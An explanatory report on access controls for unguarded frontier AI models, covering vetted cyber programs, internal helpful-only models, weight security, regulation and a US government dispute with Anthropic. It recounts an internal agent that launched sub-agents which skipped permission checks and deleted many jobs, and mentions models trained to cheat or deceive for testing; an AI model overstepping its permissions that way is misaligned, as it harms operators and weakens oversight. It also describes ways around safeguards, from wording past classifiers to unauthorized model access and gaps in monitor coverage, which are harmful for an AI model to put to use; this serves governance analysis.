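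Publishing weights doesn't spread computing power, which limits how many copies of a model a group can run and therefore how much work it gets out of the model. Suppose a government has 160,000 H200 chips and an opposition newspaper rents 16. After K3's release, the government can run 10,000 copies and the newspaper can run one. That copy would help the newspaper a lot in searching leaked documents or checking an official claim, but it would be little use against 10,000 copies working on surveillance, hacking and propaganda. Publishing a better model would improve both sides' copies without changing how many each side can run.

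Open release does even less to spread the newest abilities. People plotting a coup with a leading company's latest model could act before anyone released the weights of an equally capable one. The company's rivals might have a comparable model by then, but a newspaper that relied on open models would not.

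## What happens when the developer decides who gets the unguarded version?

Vetted access to a less guarded model keeps out most casual criminals, and the developer can cut off anyone it approved by mistake. But a private company then decides who gets the strongest tools, and the people it turns down have almost nobody to appeal to.

### One model with different guardrails

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it gave a few approved security teams the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the ones on hacking.

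The less guarded version is therefore little more than a setting on a customer's account. Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model, and it can change a customer's permissions at any time.

The filters that pass Fable's risky requests to an older model are deliberately cautious. Anthropic says they redirect requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they cover most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would find Fable frustrating. A developer can more easily justify strict public guardrails if professionals have another way to use the full model.

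This arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said it was not releasing the model publicly because such abilities would soon spread and the software industry needed time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

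By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

### Who can apply and what the companies check

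In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and all three include the Mythos models.

| Tier | Who may apply | What Anthropic asks for | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business details, a description of the work, and secure logins | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws |
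| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing, background checks on staff, and company-controlled devices | Authorized break-ins and writing attack tools |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Stricter device security, proof of authority to test vital systems, and a review involving the US government | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

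No tier permits extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and approved users may still get refusals. The program also keeps the biology safeguards.

Access has widened quickly. In April, about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. By December, an individual with a paid plan, a passport and a convincing account of their security work could apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

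By default, Anthropic stores everything that passes through a Mythos model for 30 days to look for misuse, and it logs each time an employee reads the data. Some organizations are exempt from this storage. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with an automated identity check, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. By June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users could get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for defensive work. A smaller group could get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorized break-ins.

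OpenAI now runs the program under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. It isn't available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and proof of identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the identity check includes a government ID.

Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. OpenAI reduces Astra's refusals only for Red users, who need a separate approval. An organization that wants GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval and can connect only from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed.

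Joining Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data. An organization that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention has to set up extra safety processing first. Individuals can lose access if they turn off the required account security, and may have to verify their identity again to get it back.

### Deciding by who is asking

These programs resemble a more ambitious proposal in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which starts from the difficulty of judging a request by its words alone. A model can refuse someone who asks how to modify a virus so that the immune system fails to detect it. But that person could instead ask a series of routine technical questions that a vaccine researcher might also ask, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognize.

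Wybitul proposes that developers also consider who is asking. The developer defines categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires. When a user asks about antibodies, the model starts to answer, and a classifier checks whether the answer falls into a risky category. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials and either lets the model continue or stops it.

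The response also depends on the classifier's confidence. If it labels an answer as advanced virology with high confidence, an unverified user gets a refusal and an explanation of which credentials to obtain. In a borderline case, the model finishes its answer and the system saves the exchange for review. Verified users get uninterrupted answers, which the system still logs. The system refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

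For high-risk subjects, Wybitul suggests requiring an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution. An outside company would do the checking.

A separate classifier may be less capable than the model it monitors, so users could find wording that gets past the classifier but still works on the model. Wybitul therefore suggests building the classifier into the model. As in GRAM, the developer would train a small module to hold knowledge of virology, but here the module would stay in place and trigger the credential check whenever the model used that module. Wybitul presents this part as theory and reports no experiments.

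Credentials show where someone works but not what they intend to do. A criminal can also register a company or take over an approved account. Anthropic slows this down by asking small testing firms for a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. But applicants attest to their own background checks and device security, so a dishonest firm could lie about them.

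Rejected applicants can also try again. Suppose Anthropic approves a fake security firm 5% of the time. The firm can reapply after seven days, so it could apply ten times in about ten weeks. If the decisions were independent, its chance of getting in would be:

*1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%*

They probably aren't independent, because Anthropic can compare a new application with the old ones. But the firm can improve its story each time.

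An approved user might also sell access or ask questions on behalf of someone else. OpenAI forbids sharing or reselling access. Anthropic requires separate approval before security firms can use its models for clients, and those clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Both companies still have to detect violations, and an account shared by ten strangers may look much like one used by a busy security team.

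Monitoring helps with this but reduces customers' privacy. A hospital that uses Mythos to test its network gives Anthropic a list of the network's weak points. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This should reduce the loss of privacy, if the checks catch as much as Anthropic's current monitoring does.

Wybitul acknowledges that access controls raise privacy concerns, create unequal access and sometimes block harmless requests, but expects better verification and classifiers to ease these problems. Better verification won't help an independent researcher who has no institution to vouch for her. Anthropic accepts individuals, but only for Defense Access.

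### What vetting stops and what it misses

Vetting makes misuse slower and riskier. The espionage group Vapor Panda could use DeepSeek without giving anyone a reason. It would have to invent or steal an identity to use Mythos for the same attacks, and Anthropic could close the account once it noticed the misuse. Most ordinary criminals would probably settle for an open model that is a few months behind.

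OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI has already had to correct a technical fault in its verification process, remove access from the affected individual accounts and ask those users to reapply.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord group gained unauthorized access to the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that they guessed the model's location using information about the company's past practices, which hackers had obtained from a training start-up called Mercor. According to The Next Web, the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the US government's cyber defense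 agency didn't yet have access.

The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for attacks. But it was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story, so Anthropic had either missed the intrusion or failed to stop it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with 100 people and about 95% with 3,000.

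Lindner also concluded that if a random chat group could get Mythos, China must already have it. That is a guess, although a foreign intelligence service would presumably try harder than the chat group. The group didn't have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

Anthropic has since tried a more restrictive way of sharing Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people steer the model directly. Customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, can have Mythos examine their code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. A list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the safeguard depends on customers scanning only their own code. Still, the product gives a small company much of the defensive benefit without requiring Anthropic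 to trust everyone who works there.

### Who gets chosen

The first companies to get Mythos Preview included some of the richest in the world. Two of the first recipients, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

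Those early choices still affect who gets access. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promises Glasswing members a place in the highest tier without a new review for current models, while newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review involving the US government.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies whose access it controls. It put Mythos 5 into Claude Security in August and began working with chosen partners on their products. In October, other companies could apply to use Mythos in services run by their own staff, but Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for products built on it. By December, it had begun accepting some of those applications. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for going slowly, but the delay also protected its product from competition.

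Whole countries can also miss out. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. This could make it harder for a government to use Mythos against its own people, but it also means that a company in San Francisco can deny a foreign hospital its best defensive tools because of the country the hospital is in.

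People who think a decision is wrong have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't reverse a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but being told he was ineligible. Support told him it had no way to escalate his case. Anthropic had approved him instantly for its own program. This is one person's account, but it fits a system with no independent appeal.

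Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, objects to how much everyone depends on a few private companies that don't answer to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Some security experts and open-source developers also told Nolan that Anthropic should release Mythos so that every defender could use it.

### Would wider release help attackers first?

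The developers reply that attackers would benefit sooner than defenders, because repairs take long to reach users. Anthropic lets defenders start early, which gives them time to repair some flaws first. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without guardrails. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

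Some doubt that Mythos was far enough ahead to justify the restrictions. Nolan reports that AISLE, an AI security company, found that free open models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. But AISLE's researchers gave those models the sections of code that contained the flaws. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, points out that the hard part is finding those sections among millions of lines and proving that an attack works, which Anthropic says Mythos did by itself.

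The argument for giving defenders a head start is strong, especially for widely used software that takes a long time to fix. But it doesn't show that Anthropic should be the one to choose the defenders. An independent body could run the same kind of program, publish its reasons and hear appeals, though it might take longer to approve people in an emergency.

### What restrains the owner?

Both companies publish their access rules, so outsiders can at least complain when a company breaks them. But each company writes its own rules and can change them quickly. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said that it did not have guardrails strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and said its new safeguards were robust enough.

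Anthropic had evidence for this. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's guardrails on almost any request, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic may have been right to release Fable, but it set the standard for release itself and decided that Fable met it.

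Shareholders have little power to overrule such decisions. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Its seven founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, and that each founder's ordinary shares carry 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven founders agree, they have about 61%.

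Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the special share, and that a majority usually decides. Any four founders can therefore win most shareholder votes, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

But the founders' votes don't give them control of the board, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* says the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. If Amodei tried to keep an unguarded Mythos for his own political use, he would have to answer to directors the founders couldn't vote out.

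This is probably the strongest check inside the company, but the directors would have to find out what he was doing. The trust doesn't run daily operations or approve individual customers. It could replace directors who ignored a problem, but by then the misuse might have gone on for months.

Investors mostly want the company to earn money. Anthropic is unprofitable and has $6.2 billion in debt, which gives it a reason to approve paying customers quickly. Investors would worry about a scandal or a huge lawsuit, but some might welcome exclusive access if it gave the company an advantage over competitors.

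The threat of lawsuits could make Anthropic more careful about misuse. The company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than any available insurance would cover. But the threat is limited because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion, as in the earlier example, Anthropic's entire value at listing would cover about a fifth of the damage. Lawsuits would also do little to deter a group that plans to take over the government, since it would expect to control the courts.

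Competition restrains the companies more directly. The researcher OpenAI turned down could still use Anthropic's models, and a customer Anthropic overcharges can apply to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company's newest model scored about 76% on a hacking benchmark and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies used different tasks, so the real gap may be smaller or larger. As long as several companies have models of similar ability, none of them has exclusive access. But they may also compete by approving customers with fewer checks, and competition doesn't stop a company's own staff from misusing an unguarded model before anyone outside has heard of it.

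## Which employees should be able to use an unguarded model?

Employees should be able to use an unguarded model only for work they couldn't do with a guarded one, and only until that work is finished. At a large developer, a few hundred people might need to ask it questions. Far fewer need to retrain it, and only a handful need to copy its weights. Senior executives rarely do such work, so this rule would normally give them no access, though it would be hardest to enforce against the person who runs the company.

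### Why developers keep helpful-only models

If Heron refuses to explain how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it could have explained it well. They need to find out, because someone outside the company may later get around the refusal.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes a recent example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols, Anthropic compared people using a helpful-only version of the model with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people without AI. It also used helpful-only versions to measure how well the model could evade safeguards and run covert influence campaigns.

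Developers also need these models to build guardrails. A filter that spots instructions for a nerve agent has to learn from examples, and a guarded model won't write them. Safety researchers deliberately train models to cheat or deceive to check whether the company's tests catch them.

Employees often have these models long before the public has anything comparable. Anthropic's staff were using an early Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

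### What companies disclose

Very little is public about who inside a company may use a helpful-only model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sorted its models into categories, including models that only its staff use, and assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. According to the report, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. But the report's inventory of models doesn't include how many employees can use any of them.

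OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, even if the company never releases the models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, finds the details of those safeguards vague or missing. A helpful-only model below the Critical level might not get those safeguards.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the employees and contractors who can query, fine-tune or copy their riskiest internal models, and those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Companies would report these figures to regulators confidentially, because knowing who has access and how companies monitor them could help a spy. The researchers acknowledge that their requests on insider threats go beyond what companies now report. They have good reason to keep monitoring methods secret, but publishing only the headcount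 would help a spy very little, and the public would learn whether 20 people or 2,000 can use the model.

### How many people should have access?

The earlier estimate of leaks among Mythos's outside users works for employees too. Suppose each person who can use the unguarded Heron has the same 0.1% yearly chance of leaking or abusing it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one incident a year among *n* people is:

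*1 − 0.999^n*

With 20 people, the chance is about 2%. With 1,000 people, it is about 63%.

An accident at Anthropic offers a rough check on the invented rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access.

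If 0.1% of people with access abused it each year, about 46 out of 50,000 would do so over 11 months. Anthropic later used a model to search the saved conversations for harmful biology. Its staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that hadn't come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Either very few contractors tried to misuse biology, or the search missed some who did. A few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

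The formula also counts each extra person only as a risk, though that person might report someone else's misuse. Suppose the chief executive uses Heron to plan something illegal, everyone with access can see the logs, and each has a 5% chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one person reports him is 64% with 20 people but only 23% with five. If he picks 20 people for their loyalty and each has only a 1% chance of reporting him, the chance is 18%. Keeping the group small therefore protects well against leaks but does little to stop the person who chose its members, which matters most if he wants to use the model for a coup or to plant a secret loyalty.

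A company can partly avoid this trade-off by letting more people read the logs than use the model. A security reviewer who reads the logs can report misuse by the chief executive without having access to Heron. The logs might contain a usable weapon recipe, so most reviewers should see the requests and only a summary of the answers.

### Three levels of access

Existing proposals already contain most of a workable scheme. Stix and colleagues recommend basing access on what a person's job requires and, potentially, on a security clearance. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between querying a model, fine-tuning it and having access to its weights. Heron's developer could combine these ideas with the controls that Anthropic already applies to weights:

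| Right | Approval | Logging | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | A project lead and a safety officer from another team approve a stated purpose, with an end date | Every request and answer, in a store the user can't edit | Software checks everything, and people read a sample each week |
| Fine-tuning | As for querying, plus a security officer outside the research division | The training data, the code, the person who started the run and the resulting file | Another team tests the new model for hidden behavior before anyone uses it |
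| Copying weights | Two people approve each copy, one of them outside the chief executive's control | The file, its size, its destination and both approvals | Security staff check each transfer at once and report all of them to the board |

Suppose 500 people are allowed to query Heron, 30 to fine-tune it and five to copy its weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 39% for querying, 3% for fine-tuning and 0.5% for copying. Querying incidents are the most likely but also the easiest to contain, because the developer can close an account but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

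The rules on fine-tuning and copying have to cover the ordinary, guarded Heron as well, because anyone who can fine-tune it can make a helpful-only version. A list of approved helpful-only users does little to limit access if 300 other researchers can each make their own version in an afternoon.

Approving an employee also gives access to the AI agents they run. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this because it wasn't logging the employee's AI use. The company has since added controls that would probably have blocked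 the agents.

Logs also do little good if nobody checks them. A second commentary on the same document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's checking rates. One monitor, which reads both requests and answers, covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal requests that involve tools. If an employee's misuse takes 20 requests, a 25% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, while a 0.2% sample would do so only about 4% of the time.

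These monitors mainly look for models that deceive their users or weaken the company's security. They might not flag an employee who asks for something harmful and gets it. Anthropic has other software that screens for misuse such as bioweapons work, though in February it didn't cover all internal use. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by people as well as models. It could check all use of helpful-only models now, because a few hundred testers produce far fewer requests than a whole company's coding agents.

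### Narrower models and deletion

Many testers don't need a model that complies with everything. Someone studying cyberattacks could use a version of Heron that answers questions about hacking but refuses to help with biological viruses, much as the biologists' version of Claude keeps its hacking safeguards. If this tester were a criminal, the model would help him with only one kind of crime. A developer that trained its model with removable modules, as in GRAM, could also delete the virology module from the tester's copy, so he would gain less by removing its remaining refusals.

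Narrower models don't suit every test, because some dangerous projects combine several fields. A tester with only a hacking model can't measure how well Heron would plan an attack on a laboratory, so a few people will still need the fully helpful-only version. Each narrow version is also another file to track, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies may never evaluate the variants they make for small research projects. It recommends automatically checking every internal model to decide which ones need full testing and stronger security.

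The developer should delete each variant on the date set when it approved the project. The developer loses little by doing this, because it can keep the training data and recipe and remake the model if an auditor wants to repeat a test. But deleting one file doesn't remove backups or copies on other machines, and the ordinary weights remain. Deletion mainly keeps forgotten models from accumulating unmonitored. Delaney and colleagues include retired but highly capable models in their access counts for a similar reason.

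Strict rules can also hinder safety work. A team building filters may need a helpful-only model every day. If approval takes two weeks, the team may use a weaker model or bypass the rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking employees how tighter security would affect their work before imposing it. Approving a whole project once, instead of each request, would avoid most of the delay for people who only query the model.

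### Rules for the people at the top

Requiring two approvers works only if they are independent. Suppose each approves 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad requests get past both. If the chief executive can dismiss both, they may well approve anything he asks for.

At least one of the two people who approve access to the weights should answer to someone other than the chief executive. Stix and colleagues propose a board to oversee internal use of advanced models and a team to enforce its decisions through monitoring and human review. Anthropic's directors, most of whom answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could appoint an approver whom the chief executive couldn't fire. Someone should also monitor the engineers who run the approval software, because they could grant access that both approvers had refused.

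The same rules should apply to executives' accounts. A chief executive who wants to query the helpful-only Heron should have to give a purpose and an end date, and shouldn't be able to turn off logging. He can learn from the testers' results whether the model is dangerous, without using it himself.

The security team could have emergency access for attacks on the company, when there may not be time to wait for a committee. This access would last a day and automatically alert the board. Someone could still misuse the model during that day, but not secretly. A board that likes what that person is doing might let them continue, which no approval system can prevent.

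### Theft by outsiders and employees

In May 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out security levels for protecting model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* explains that a system at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insider threats. At level 4, it can stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations. At level 5, the highest, it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

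Two years later, the essay put the leading companies at roughly level 3. That rating may be too high for protection against insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to protect its strongest models against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It counted insiders as "sophisticated" if they had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Its defenses were therefore not meant to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

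Anthropic said in its August report that no leading developer could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state hackers. It expects stealing weights to become more tempting as companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, because theft will then be easier relative to other ways of getting an unguarded model.

Some of Anthropic's controls still make theft slower. The company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If Heron's weights fill 1.5 terabytes, a thief could copy them out in 25 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need about 42 hours at ten megabytes a second, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic also allows only approved software on employees' devices and makes people with privileged accounts log in again every hour.

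*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should first raise security for internal models that are riskier than anything they sell, including helpful-only models. Starting with a few models is more practical than rebuilding the whole company's security. But protecting only the helpful-only weights would do little against theft, because a thief could take the guarded weights and cheaply remove the refusals. The stronger protection should cover every copy of the most capable model.

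Background checks help too, but they can't reliably identify a foreign agent or predict who will give in to blackmail. Delaney and colleagues suggest confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. A government can also impose a cruder test, such as nationality. In June 2026, a White House order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the newest models.

### What the law requires

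California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have almost the same text on developers' internal use of their own models. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from this use. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

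A developer has to follow its plan, but neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan contains. A company could apparently let every engineer use a helpful-only model if its plan said so and explained how the company managed the risk. The laws make the problem harder to ignore, but they let each company decide how many employees get access.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal use, but its Code of Practice does. Companies that sign the code must protect models against insider threats, describe their security to the EU's AI Office, and tell the office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Companies that don't sign aren't bound by the code, but they still have to show that they comply with the act.

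SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. But a company can only report an incident it has noticed, and Anthropic took 11 months to notice that its contractors' filters were off.

Delaney and colleagues would also require a company to write a detailed argument that using a helpful-only model internally was safe before doing so, including the strongest objections to its own conclusion. If a serious breach undermined that argument, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. Regulators would then have a specific argument to challenge, provided they had the staff to do it.

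### Auditors and whistleblowers

Outside auditors can find weaknesses that a company has missed or played down. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported, partly because the section relied on a survey of too few people. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

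Auditors can see material that the public can't. When METR (2026) reviewed whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, it received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. But an auditor who works at a company's invitation sees only what the company shows. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft and published the model's criticism that the company had removed all details of one of the most informative incidents, but it didn't restore them. To check for misuse by executives, an auditor would need complete access logs and the right to question staff without a manager present.

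An employee may notice misuse that never appears in a log. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, but withhold a report from anyone accused in it.

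These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a database engineer who stumbles on the chief executive's secret account may not qualify. The law also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An executive's use of Heron to rig an election might not meet that definition. A law aimed at this danger would protect anyone, including contractors, who reported unlogged use of an unguarded model or an attempt to get around the approval rules. It would also need to offer somewhere to report besides the government, in case officials were involved.

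## What happens when a government takes or limits access without owning the model?

A government that doesn't own a model can still demand access from the developer, or order the developer to keep the model from others. The US government did both in 2026. It blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. It also barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which cut off access for everyone. Another supplier made a deal with the military within hours of Anthropic's refusal, so the military still had AI.

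The danger depends on what the government does with its access. When an agency tests Heron without guardrails, a small team learns what the model can do and writes a report. An army that uses Heron has the model's abilities for as long as it has a copy. A ministry that decides who else may have Heron can deny it to criminals, foreign rivals or political opponents without running it. A government can do all of this through soft nationalization, without taking an equity stake or taking over the company.

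### The military as a user

In March 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

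In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

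On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would imply that the military needed Claude, even though the designation would treat it as a security risk.

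Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even non-military business. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that it would sue.

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than the government's language suggested. The company couldn't see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. It could only supply a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The only other limits it could place on the department were the ones it trained into the weights.

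### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, Section 4713, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the case under Section 3252. She temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had no reason to think it would sabotage anything. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo,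 told Amodei "we are very close here" in an email about a contract.

The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. By then, the order had led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with worries and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under Section 4713. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, when the harm to Anthropic was mainly financial.

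On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the majority's central argument that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. The majority also thought the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

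Michael's memo partly supports both courts on motive. It says that Anthropic became a greater risk when it insisted on its terms, and a greater one still when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", every developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests manipulates it, so any guarded model could qualify as a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review adds that even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might qualify. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the government could blacklist any contractor that openly enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

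For now, both rulings stand. The Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court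 would probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

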